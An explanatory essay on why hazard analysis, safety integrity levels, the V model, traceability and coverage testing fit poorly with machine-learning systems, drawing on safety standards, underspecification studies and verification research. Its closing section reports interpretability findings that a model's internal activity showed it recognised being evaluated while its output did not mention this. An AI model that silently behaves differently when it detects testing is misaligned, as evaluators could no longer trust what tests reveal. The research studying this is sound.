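# Why traditional risk frameworks struggle with machine-learning systems that learn over time and lack well-defined requirements

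## What do conventional risk frameworks assume about the systems they assess?

Engineers assess risk by systematically working out how a system could harm people, how likely and severe the harm would be, and what must be in place before anyone uses the system. They developed the usual methods for machinery, vehicles, aircraft and industrial plant, and later extended them to the software that controls these systems. The methods depend on requirements, which are statements of what a system must or must not do to meet the needs of the people it serves or affects. A specification is a set of requirements precise enough to determine, for any input, whether an output is acceptable. Assessors check the system against its specification, approve it, and expect it to stay the same.

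In machine learning, developers fit a mathematical model to data instead of writing out rules, so the finished system does many things that nobody specified. Some systems also keep changing after approval. Developers already use machine learning in cars, medical imaging and industrial robots, where a mistake can injure someone. The people who assess these systems have inherited methods designed for a different kind of product.

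### From hazard to approval

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, published a basic guide to its general safety standard, IEC 61508 (IEC, 2004). The guide uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, an interlock (a switch on the cover, wired to the motor) cuts the power and applies a brake.

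The engineers first look for hazards, which are conditions in which a system can cause harm. Here the hazard is a blade that still turns while a hand can reach it. They then rate the risk, which combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The injury could be a bruise or the loss of a hand. The likelihood depends partly on whether someone lifts the cover many times a day or less than once a month.

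The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) provides a grid for rating risk. Assessors give each possible accident one of four severity categories and a probability level, then read off the risk. The loss of a hand would count as "critical" because it is a permanent partial disability. If the accident is likely to happen at some time in the machine's life, the risk is "serious". If the engineers can make it "improbable", generally less than one chance in a million, the risk falls to "medium", and only removing the hazard can lower it further. *System Safety* also ranks the remedies, from most to least preferred: a design without the hazard, a design that makes the harm rarer or milder, an engineered device such as an interlock, a warning device, and finally signs, training and protective clothing.

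Once the engineers have chosen an interlock, they write down what it must do. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the interlock must cut the power and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second. The engineers also assign the function an integrity level, which sets how rigorously they must develop it, given the harm its failure could do. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4, and the interlock in the example has SIL 2. The level applies to everything the function depends on, including the motor and the brake. According to IEC, both the function and its integrity level "must be fully determined before designing" starts.

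An integrity level means different things for a brake and a program. Engineers can measure how quickly brakes wear out by observing many identical ones, whereas a programming mistake recurs whenever the same conditions do. The Department of Defense therefore holds that nobody can base the failure probability of a software function on historical data, and it grades software by the work that developers must do. At the most demanding grade, they analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and run in-depth safety tests. At the least demanding grade that still has safety duties, they only run safety tests. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) states the principle behind this practice, which is that if developers work with adequate rigour, the remaining risk from software failure is acceptable. Anyone who applies this principle is inferring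 how the software will behave from how people built it, and that inference can only be as good as the methods they used.

Once the design is finished, the engineers verify and validate it. They verify that the system meets its specification, and validate that the system, and therefore its specification, serves the real purpose. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes verification as showing that the developers built the system correctly, and validation as showing that they built the right one. An inspector who lifts the cover by 5 mm and sees the blade stop after 0.8 seconds has verified the interlock. But if operators clean the blade through the outlet chute with the cover shut, the interlock fails validation even though it passed verification.

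The developers collect all this in a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Salay and Czarnecki describe a safety case for a function in a car that contains the hazards, the goals that address them, the requirements derived from those goals, and the results of checks and tests. It must also include an argument that the hazards and requirements are adequately complete. A good safety case gives traceability, a recorded link from each hazard to a requirement, to the part of the design that meets it, and to the test that checks it. For the blade, the record would link the reachable moving blade to the one-second rule, then to the switch and brake, and then to the inspector's timing.

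Somebody with authority then accepts the risk that remains. In the US military this has to happen before the system exposes anyone to a known hazard, and the government keeps a record of the accepted configuration for the life of the system. Maintenance staff then test the switch and replace the brake pads, while the office in charge collects accident reports and user feedback and monitors changes in the hardware, software, users or task. If it finds a new hazard, or a known one proves worse than expected, the Department of Defense requires someone with authority to accept the risk again.

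### The V model

Engineers often draw the design and test stages as a letter V. Going down the left arm, they break the safety requirements into requirements for each part. At the bottom, they build the parts. Going up the right arm, they test each part, then the parts together, then the whole machine. Each design stage has a test stage opposite it.

Suppose that a small program sits between the switch on the cover and the motor. The V for the blade would then look roughly like this, from top to bottom, with the time shares invented for illustration:

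| On the way down, the engineers write | On the way up, they test |
|---|---|
| The safety requirement: cover up by 5 mm, blade stopped within one second | The whole machine: lift the cover and time the blade |
| The architecture: switch, program, motor circuit and brake, with 0.1 second for the electronics and 0.9 for the braking | The connected parts: check that each signal arrives, in order and on time |
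| The detailed design of the program: which switch signals produce a stop command | The program alone: feed it every switch signal and check the command |

At each stage of the left arm, engineers also verify the new document against the one above it, for instance by confirming that the two time shares add up to no more than a second. The National Academies advise having a team separate from the builders do verification and validation. The current version of the machinery standard IEC 62061 (IEC, 2026) includes independence requirements for both activities for software.

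Everything on the right arm depends on something on the left. A tester who measures 1.1 seconds looks up the requirement and records a failure. Without the requirement, the tester could report the time but not call it a pass or a fail.

### Where these methods are in force

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions in electrical and programmable equipment, and other committees base their industries' standards on it. Its second edition dates from 2010. Voting on a third edition, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The new edition's scope includes a clarification on artificial intelligence. ISO 26262 is the version for cars, with integrity levels from A to D. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 software methods in it, from coding guidelines to ways of deriving test cases from requirements.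 DO-178C covers software in aircraft. MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard with the risk grid, covers systems from design through to disposal.

Banks have similar but looser guidance for the statistical models they use to estimate values and predict events. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other US regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. It covers financial harm but sets out a similar sequence of steps: a clear statement of purpose, tests during development, validation that generally comes before first use, and monitoring afterwards. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself.

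The bank guidance combines risk assessment and risk management, which people often confuse, as Khlaaf (2023) pointed out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. In a risk assessment, assessors identify, evaluate and report the risks of one system. A risk-management framework is a continuous process for managing all of an organisation's risks, and it draws on individual assessments. A bank is doing risk assessment when it validates a single model. It is doing risk management when it keeps an inventory of its models, decides who is responsible for each, and looks for problems that could affect several at once because they share data or assumptions. Good management does not make up for a weak assessment. For example, a factory could assign an owner to every machine and audit each one yearly, yet still run an unsafe blade that takes three seconds to stop.

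### Learned systems and learning systems

Suppose the builder now wants to replace the machine's switch with a camera, so that the blade stops whenever a hand comes near. It is hard to write a pixel-by-pixel rule for what a hand looks like, so the builder trains a model, which is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values that turns an image into a probability that a hand is present. Developers collect images, and people label each one "hand" or "no hand". A training program repeatedly runs the images through the formula, measures how far the results are from the labels, and adjusts the values to reduce the average error. The developers then test the model on labelled images that they had held back. If it makes too many mistakes, they can plot its accuracy against the amount of training data to estimate how many more images they need. Nobody writes a functional specification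 for the component; as the National Academies put it, a set of training examples takes its place. Khlaaf concludes that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

When training is over, the developers can freeze the values and install the camera. It is then a learned system, which treats identical images the same way until the developers release a new version. A learning system keeps adjusting itself from data while in use. If the camera took every alarm that an operator cancelled as a new example of "no hand", its values would shift from week to week. After a month with impatient operators, the blade might keep turning when a gloved hand came near, although no engineer had touched the machine. Frequent retraining reduces the practical difference between learned and learning systems. For systems that will encounter new kinds of object, the National Academies call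 for an "outer loop" of collecting data on those objects and retraining. Each pass through the loop gives the assessor another learned system to examine.

### Four assumptions

An assessor who approves the original interlock relies on four assumptions, and the interlock is close to the best case for all of them. The IEC classifies simple arrangements of switches and relays that cut power to a motor as "low complexity" because engineers know how each component can fail and can work out completely what the system does when one fails.

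Conventional risk frameworks assume that a system's safety requirements are complete. IEC 61508 requires them in full before design starts, and Salay and Czarnecki find the same assumption in the left arm of the V model in ISO 26262 and in aerospace. Engineers don't have to write down everything the machine is for, only its safety requirements. IEC recognizes that they sometimes fail to do this, and it lists incorrect specifications and missing safety requirements among the causes of dangerous failure. But under this assumption, a gap is an error that more careful work would have closed.

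Engineers can trace the design to the requirements. Anyone who asks why the machine has a brake can follow the record back to the one-second rule and the hazard behind it. Anyone who changes the brake can see which requirement the change could affect and which test to repeat. This works because people designed each part for a job they could name.

The assessor uses the evidence to estimate risk. For the switch and the brake, it includes failure rates from many identical parts. For the program, it consists of test results and a record of rigorous work. IEC accepts that no one can test every behaviour of a complex programmable system, so the assessor has to infer from the tested cases what will happen in the untested ones. This is easy for the interlock, because a cover that trips the switch at 5 mm will have tripped it by 50 mm.

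Conventional risk frameworks assume that the approved system stays the same. When parts such as brake pads wear, maintenance returns the machine to the condition that the authority approved. Replacing a motor is a change that somebody decides on, records and can assess before the machine runs again.

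## Why can the behaviour of a learned system not be fully written down?

The interlock's engineers could state its safety requirement in one sentence. Many of the checks in ISO 26262 depend on having such a statement, and Salay and Czarnecki ask what it would be for a car that has to recognise pedestrians.

### What counts as a pedestrian?

Engineers can partially specify what counts as a pedestrian by writing down properties that settle some cases and leave the rest open. Salay and Czarnecki offer a sufficient condition, which is that anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian. Many pedestrians don't meet this condition, such as someone who is sitting in a wheelchair, has lost an arm, or is standing with their head behind a road sign. Salay and Czarnecki also offer a necessary condition, which is that practically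 every pedestrian is less than 8 feet (about 2.4 metres) tall. This excludes lorries and most lamp posts, but not dogs or litter bins. Together, the two conditions leave open everything under 8 feet tall that isn't a complete standing figure, which includes many of the things on an ordinary street.

Adding more conditions doesn't help much, because of what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. They write the rule about legs and arms as an exact formula in formal logic, but a camera produces a grid of numbers. To check the formula against the grid, the car would need definitions of "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head" in terms of pixels, and those are as hard to write as a definition of "pedestrian". Software can get around this by fitting a jointed figure to the image, but developers have to train part of that from examples too.

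People recognise pedestrians without such a definition. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules only partly capture human categories and that examples are needed to convey the rest. Developers often choose machine learning for this reason.

A learned system is hard to assess without a complete rule to check it against, so Salay and Czarnecki want developers to justify using machine learning. They think engineers should program any safety requirement they can specify completely. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" meets that condition because radar or laser sensors with conventional signal processing can find obstacles of any kind, but "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" does not. The obstacle requirement is also stricter, since every pedestrian is an obstacle, so it may be enough for a car that only has to avoid people. It isn't enough if the car is bound to hit one of two obstacles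 and has to know which one is a person.

The builder of the blade machine could similarly avoid having to define a hand by running a light beam across the opening and stopping the blade whenever anything breaks the beam. The builder needs the camera only if material has to pass through the opening while the blade is turning.

### Training data as a specification

If the builder does need the camera, the training examples take the place of a written specification. The National Academies point out that such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible input, such as every combination of camera image and laser scan. Even a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take more than 10^24,000 forms. Nearly all of them are meaningless noise, but nobody has a list of the meaningful ones.

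A written requirement covers cases that its author never thought about. "5 mm or more" applies to a cover that someone lifts by 7.3 mm, even if no engineer considered that figure. A training set gives answers only for particular inputs. The National Academies explain that developers have to assume a kind of smoothness to extend those answers to all other inputs, so that an input between several training examples should get a response between theirs. This assumption is safe for the interlock. Deciding which images lie "between" a bare hand and a hand in a wet glove is much harder, and some learning algorithms don't behave smoothly.

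Salay and Czarnecki also note that nothing guarantees that a training set represents the inputs the system will meet. If the builder photographs one factory in summer, the set may contain no gloves. The labels can be wrong too. For object recognition, someone has to draw a box around each object in each image and name the object. The National Academies warn that missing or badly placed boxes can damage performance. A reviewer can spot a wrong number in a one-page requirement fairly quickly, but has to go through the images to find a missing box.

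Dangerous situations are often rare, so even a representative data set contains few examples of them. Suppose that 50 out of 100,000 images show a dark glove against a dark background. A model that misses all 50 and gets everything else right is 99.95% accurate. The National Academies explain that because training reduces the average error, it tends to improve performance on common cases even when this worsens performance on rare ones. The labels do not indicate that somebody could lose a hand in the situations those 50 images show.

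A finished model's agreement with its training set also doesn't verify its behaviour. Salay and Czarnecki do not count training as verification, because the developers fitted the model to the answers in that set. The held-back images are a fairer test, but they usually come from the same collection, so the test will have no images of gloves if the collection has none.

### Models that pass the same test

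The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to use snow in the background as important evidence of a bear. If most of the bears in a photo collection are standing in snow, a model that detects snow will give much the same answers as one that detects bears, and testing on photos from that collection will hardly distinguish the two.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data of the same kind as the training data. These models may still behave very differently on other kinds of data, and the training process has no way to select the right one.

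The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days they remain infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal only that difference. To use invented numbers, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early counts equally well. But with the first pair of values, about 30% of the population will be ill at the peak, and with the second, about 1.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, their predictions differed by orders of magnitude depending on the value of D at which the fitting program started. They had generated the data from the same equations they were fitting, so the form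 of the model was exactly right, but the early data didn't contain enough information to determine both unknowns.

D'Amour and colleagues then ran a similar test on image recognition. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard model for classifying photographs, on the ImageNet collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes random choices in training, such as the model's starting values. They tested all 50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on heavily pixelated versions. They did the same with 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, whose developers had first trained it on a much bigger collection.

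| Model | Ordinary photographs: average accuracy (standard deviation) | Pixelated photographs: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 50 copies | 75.9% (0.1) | 19.7% (2.4) |
| BiT, 30 copies | 86.2% (0.1) | 55.5% (0.8) |

The copies of ResNet-50 had practically the same scores on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, a copy one standard deviation above the average scored nearly five percentage points higher than a copy one standard deviation below it. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict how well it would do on pixelated ones. Even on ordinary photographs, two copies with almost the same score gave different labels to 16% of the images on average. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, the figure was 51%.

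Nobody would rely on a model with 20% accuracy, so the pixelated photographs are an extreme case. BiT also did much better than ResNet-50 and its copies varied less, which suggests that larger models and more data help. But BiT's copies still varied several times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, and tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Accuracy varied more between the copies on the new camera than on the standard test, and chance was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007), although there were only 287 images from the new camera. For two of the copies, they also compared the predicted probabilities of disease with how often patients actually had it. The two copies' results were nearly identical on the four familiar types of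 camera but clearly different on the fifth. An assessor deciding which copy to approve from the standard results alone would have had no reason to choose one over the other.

A model can also pick up the wrong rule because that rule scores better on the available data, which D'Amour and colleagues distinguish from underspecification. One model for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions doctors already thought were cancerous. The marks reflected the doctors' opinion, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. A developer who retrained that model on the same data could expect the same fault. With an underspecified process, retraining may produce a different fault each time, even if the developers change only the seed, so evidence about one copy is weak evidence about the next.

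### Three gaps

A specification for a learned system can fall short for three different reasons, and more careful writing deals with only some of them.

Some requirements can't be written because nobody yet knows they will be needed. The National Academies describe roads and hospitals as open worlds, where a system will encounter new kinds of vehicle or new diseases even under the conditions it was designed for. Engineers can't write a requirement about a vehicle that nobody has invented. A general rule, such as "slow down for anything unfamiliar", only helps if the system can tell what is unfamiliar. Developers can't easily collect examples of unfamiliar things, because once they have a picture of a strange vehicle, they will usually want to train the system on it, which makes it familiar.

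People know what a system needs to do but can't formalise it, as with detecting pedestrians or runways. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey by researchers at Airbus and the University of Toulouse, considers a function that finds the runway in a camera image. Any pilot could say whether the function had got it right, but no text or conventional model can define every way a runway might look in different weather and light, through sensors with their own biases. Developers therefore use millions of images, which the survey calls "betting that the data experience will complete the requirement capture". They must also describe the operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions under which the function is designed to work properly, and show that the images represent those conditions well enough.

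**Developers can sometimes state a requirement exactly even though the training data don't contain it.** D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to score how similar two sentences are. One reasonable requirement is that "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking" should be equally similar to "a doctor is walking", so the difference between the two scores should be zero. All 100 versions did about equally well at the main task, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and those that people gave. But the correlation between each version's score differences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The training examples didn't determine how the model should treat gender, so the result varied with the random seed used in training. Here, at least, the developers could have stated the requirement and tested for it.

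### What can engineers prove?

Engineers can state some requirements exactly, and they are getting much better at proving that software meets them. For example, "the program never crashes" is precise enough for a mathematical proof that covers every input, and a computer can check each step of the proof. This process, called formal verification, used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make it vastly cheaper. He argued that an AI system can write nonsense without doing any harm, because a small, reliable proof checker will reject an invalid proof and make the system try again.

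The following year, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Anthropic's language model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The project began with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for failures. Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned the expected result of each test into a formal property, Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Assuming a particular model of the processor and operating system, the proofs show that 239 test programs will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check inside the program).

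A week later, the security company Zellic published a proof about a program for x86 processors, which are much more widely used. The proof covers the program's behaviour on Linux from beginning to end (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

A fuzz test, like a training set, covers only some of the possible inputs. The proofs cover every input up to the size limit, far more than anyone could test. When engineers can state a property, they no longer have to assume that the untested cases resemble the tested ones.

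But someone has to specify the property to be proved. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) makes this point about TLA+, a language for describing and checking software designs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, think that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easier to produce (*The proof is in the spec*, 2026). The 123 libraries were a favourable case because their fuzz tests already defined failure. That definition had nothing to do with what each library was for, so a library that displayed every photograph upside down could still pass with a proof that it never crashes.

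Specifications can go wrong even for ordinary programs whose purpose is easy to explain. Someone might specify that a sorting program's output must be in ascending order, but forget to require that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always returned an empty list would then be provably correct. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether AI can write programs along with proofs that they are correct. They found arguably mistaken specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. They also found that two specifications of the same task could differ because each formalised a different but defensible reading of it. Still, a careful reader can find the missing requirement in the sorting example and add it.

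Nobody can add the missing line for the camera on the blade machine. Engineers could prove that its program never crashes and that it sends the stop command whenever the model's probability for a hand goes above 10%, but both proofs would also hold for a model full of random numbers. The engineers want to prove that the program sends the command whenever the image shows a hand, and for that they need a definition of "shows a hand". They could use labels provided by people, but these exist only for images that someone has collected. If they used a second trained model as the definition, they would prove only that the two models agree.

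Researchers can prove some properties of learned models, for instance that no change below a certain size to the pixels of a given image will alter the model's answer. In 2025 the National Academies described these methods as highly restrictive and unable to cope with large networks. Proofs that need less computation may remove the limit on size, but each proof would still start from an image that somebody had labelled and extend the label only to images that are almost identical, pixel by pixel. If the labelled image showed a hand near a machine, a photograph of the same hand from the other side of the machine would differ in thousands of pixels, so the proof would not cover it.

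Judgement is at least as hard to specify as perception. Suppose that a clinic wants a system to pick out the skin lesions that a doctor should examine urgently. The best available standard is what good doctors would decide, but the developers have only a record of past decisions, and the accompanying images may still show surgeons' ink marks. They could instead write an exact rule, such as "flag every lesion wider than 6 mm", and prove that the program follows it, but the program would still miss a dangerous lesion 4 mm wide.

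## Which steps of a conventional assessment stop working?

Assessors have no complete specification for a camera that recognises hands, or for a program that picks out dangerous skin lesions. This matters because engineers have long relied on specifications to make up for the lack of a measured failure rate for software.

### Failure rates for parts, rigour for programs

Random failures are breakdowns that happen at a measurable rate, such as a brake wearing out. Engineers developed two standard techniques with these failures in mind. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list how each part of a machine can fail and what would happen. If the contacts of the cover switch weld together, the motor keeps running when someone lifts the cover. In fault tree analysis, they start from the accident and work backwards through the failures that could cause it. Suppose the switch and the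 brake each fail once in 10,000 openings. Either failure leaves the blade turning, so the engineers add the two rates and get about one in 5,000. If they fit a second switch, the machine loses the signal only when both switches fail, which happens once in 100 million openings if the switches fail independently.

A systematic failure comes from a mistake in requirements, design or data. Khlaaf gives the example of two parts of a program that wrongly use the same variable at the same time. Engineers would learn little by watching a thousand copies of the program, because every copy contains the mistake. Running a second copy as a backup wouldn't help either, since both would fail on the same input. Engineers have to find the mistake and correct the design.

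Khlaaf describes a safety integrity level as a target for the probability that a safety function fails when needed. Hardware engineers can compare measured failure rates with the target, while software developers have to rely on rigorous work, known as "production excellence".

When the Department of Defense grades software in *System Safety*, it replaces probability with the software's degree of control over the hardware. Suppose the camera's program alone decides whether the blade stops, and nothing else could stop it before an injury. The software then has the highest degree of control. Because the loss of a hand is "critical", the developers must meet the most demanding grade, which includes analyses of the design and code. If an independent light beam could still stop the blade in time, they could skip the code analysis.

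Developers who don't complete the most demanding set of tasks must record the software's contribution to risk as "high". The manager in charge then chooses between paying for the missing work and asking someone with authority to accept a high risk. For a camera that uses machine learning, the missing work may be impossible, because nobody wrote down the design that the developers are supposed to analyse.

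An assessor of the camera has neither kind of evidence. A frozen model doesn't wear out, so it has no failure rate like a brake's. If it misses a dark glove against a dark background, every copy will miss the same glove, so the failure is systematic. Developers can count the model's mistakes on a set of test images, but the result depends on which images they chose. Rigorous development doesn't provide the missing evidence, because it needs a specification to check each stage against. Khlaaf argues that even formal techniques assume that developers can determine what a system does by how they design and build it.

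Khlaaf still recommends *System Safety* as a basis for assessing AI because it covers whole systems and not just parts. Khlaaf also reuses its grid of severity and probability. In one example, a skin-cancer classifier may miss cancers in patients who aren't white, and the assessor rates this risk "critical" and "probable". Khlaaf doesn't say how an assessor would arrive at "probable", and calls the failure probability of AI systems an open problem. The grid can still help a team discuss and rank its concerns, but the classifier's "probable" rating is an opinion rather than a measurement, which it could be for the brake.

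### Where traceability breaks

In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, described how machine learning interrupts the record that links hazards to requirements and design. The FAA writes that designers can normally justify each requirement by the level above it, as with the 0.9 seconds for braking and the one-second rule, but that with a trained model "those links are broken".

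The model is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the previous layer using adjustable values called weights. A large network may have thousands of weights or far more, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. The FAA concludes that the trained network itself is, in effect, the lowest level of requirements.

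Engineers can still use conventional methods for the chip and program that run the network, but they can trace both only to the network's definition, not to the requirement to find hands.

Some traceability remains in the steps before the trained network. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that developers can trace a general requirement such as "identify pedestrians" to a hazard. They can also write requirements for the training data and check the images against them. Traceability fails between the images and the trained network.

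The gap widens when developers use a network for more of the system. Some developers have trained a single network to steer a car directly from camera images, without separate components for finding the lane or planning a path. Even if researchers find distinct parts inside such a network, those parts may change arbitrarily when developers retrain it on slightly different data, leaving engineers without stable components to write requirements for. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage this design.

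Engineers disagree about whether FMEA still works. The FAA expects difficulties because developers may be unable to identify a learned system's abnormal behaviour in advance. Khlaaf considers the method unsuitable because it looks for defects in individual parts. Salay and colleagues see nothing new in how learned components fail. The causes may be unusual, such as a faulty training set, but they argue that the result is an incorrect output for some input, as with most software.

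Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as a part. An engineer can treat the whole camera as one part, record "misses a hand" as a failure mode, and work out that the blade would keep turning. This is useful and requires no knowledge of neural networks. But the engineer can't say which hands the camera will miss or how often, and listing the network's neurons as separate parts wouldn't help.

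### Code review and code coverage

In a code review, someone reads a program to look for mistakes, and might notice that the interlock's program waits for the cover to rise by 5 cm instead of 5 mm. The program that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds, and it can stay the same whatever the network has learned. A reviewer could therefore find no mistakes in it even if the network failed to recognise any hands. Some coding rules also no longer apply. ISO 26262 has a rule against using the same variable name for several purposes, but Salay and colleagues note that a trained model has nothing that corresponds to it.

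Testers use code coverage to measure how much of a program their tests have run. If the interlock's program has a few lines for dealing with a broken wire but no test simulates one, those lines never run, coverage stays below 100%, and the testers know what they have missed.

An ordinary neural network for images performs the same operations on every image, just with different numbers. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) reports that a single randomly chosen input can easily achieve 100% code coverage. For the blade machine, one photograph of an empty workbench might be enough, and the testers would still know nothing about how the camera responds to hands.

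Testers of safety-critical software also use a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). As *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a machine's blade may run only when the cover is shut and the start button is on, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the cover shut, and one with only the button on. A neural network has no such written conditions, so researchers have proposed measures based on neurons, including versions of MC/DC that use the effect of a change in one neuron on another.

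The simplest of these is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that two test images were enough to reach 100% coverage on a small network that reads handwritten digits, because most images activated all its neurons. Testers could still find unusual behaviour after that point. More recent measures are finer, and some described in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) distinguish the main range of a neuron's activity from its boundaries.

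There is weak evidence that neuron-based measures help testers find mistakes. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites several studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of natural inputs a network got wrong. The studies did find a positive correlation when the tests included adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

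*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes one experiment that used a neuron-based version of modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) to measure 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. Sets with more adversarial inputs tended to have lower coverage, with a correlation of −0.54. The experiment was small, with one network and one method of altering images, but it gives testers no reason to treat high coverage as a sign of a demanding test.

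### How much of ISO 26262 still applies?

Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure how much of the car safety standard ISO 26262 developers can still use. They assessed the 2011 edition, which a 2018 edition has replaced. They counted 83 software methods but scored only the 41 they classed as verification or testing. The other 42 include coding guidelines and ways of handling errors. The total depends on how one counts, since their earlier study with Queiroz listed 75 techniques.

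For each method, they judged whether developers could still apply it if either the specification or an understandable model were missing. They then weighted the methods by how strongly ISO 26262 recommends them:

S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Here *a* is the integrity level, from A to D, and the sums run over all methods *m* of one type, either verification or testing. C(m) is 1 if developers can apply the method and 0 if they can't. R(m, a) is 1 if ISO 26262 recommends the method at that level and 2 if it highly recommends it. Suppose there were only three methods, two highly recommended and one recommended, and developers could no longer apply one of the highly recommended ones. The score would be (2 + 1) / (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.6.

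Salay and Czarnecki averaged the scores over the four integrity levels, which differed very little:

| Condition | Verification methods still applicable | Testing methods still applicable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Testers rarely need to see inside a system, so they lose almost nothing when they can't interpret it. But they need to know what the correct output is, and without a specification they lose about half of their methods by weight. Verification is harder in both cases, especially when people can't interpret the model.

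A neural network that detects pedestrians usually has both gaps. Salay and Czarnecki give no scores for that combination, but a method that one gap makes unusable stays unusable when both are present. The scores for such a network can therefore be no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

These figures are less exact than they look. Salay and Czarnecki used their own judgement to mark each method as applicable or not, and another team might reasonably arrive at different scores. Their earlier study with Queiroz also had a middle category for methods that developers could adapt. It included walkthroughs, in which people go through a design step by step, because nobody can do this directly with a neural network. They found other methods, such as fault injection, easier to transfer than one might expect. Developers can inject faults by breaking links in the network or changing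 its weights at random.

The scores also don't measure how many faults each method finds. Testers can easily measure code coverage on a neural network, but they learn very little from it.

### Can people interpret a neural network?

People can interpret some learned models, such as a Bayesian network for weather, where each node can represent something familiar like temperature or type of precipitation. Training doesn't label the neurons in a neural network this way. If reviewers could still interpret the network, they could find some mistakes without a specification. Salay and Czarnecki point out that anyone can recognise bad logic in a pedestrian detector, because everyone knows what pedestrians look like. A reviewer who saw that a bear detector depended on snow would also know that something was wrong.

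To serve as evidence of safety, an explanation has to describe how the model actually reached its answer. Developers can also train a system to produce the kind of justification a person might give. Salay and Czarnecki think such a justification may be easier to follow but can't serve as evidence of safety, because it doesn't reflect the model's internal process.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on a long-term plan to understand neural networks completely, by dividing them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) reported in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team had shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It did so partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written output may miss something.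 The team also investigates why models have behaved badly in particular incidents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind.

An investigator can learn a lot about one incident without understanding the whole network. But an assessor who wants to verify a system before anyone uses it needs to know about situations that haven't happened yet. The more ambitious plan, to understand the whole network, might have provided that knowledge.

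*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for turning a network's internal activity into text. The method trains one language model to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the information in the activity. The researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the internal activity indicated that the model was being evaluated, although its output didn't mention this. They checked their findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. An assessor can therefore use a description to decide where to look, but it isn't yet the kind of explanation that Salay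 and Czarnecki require.

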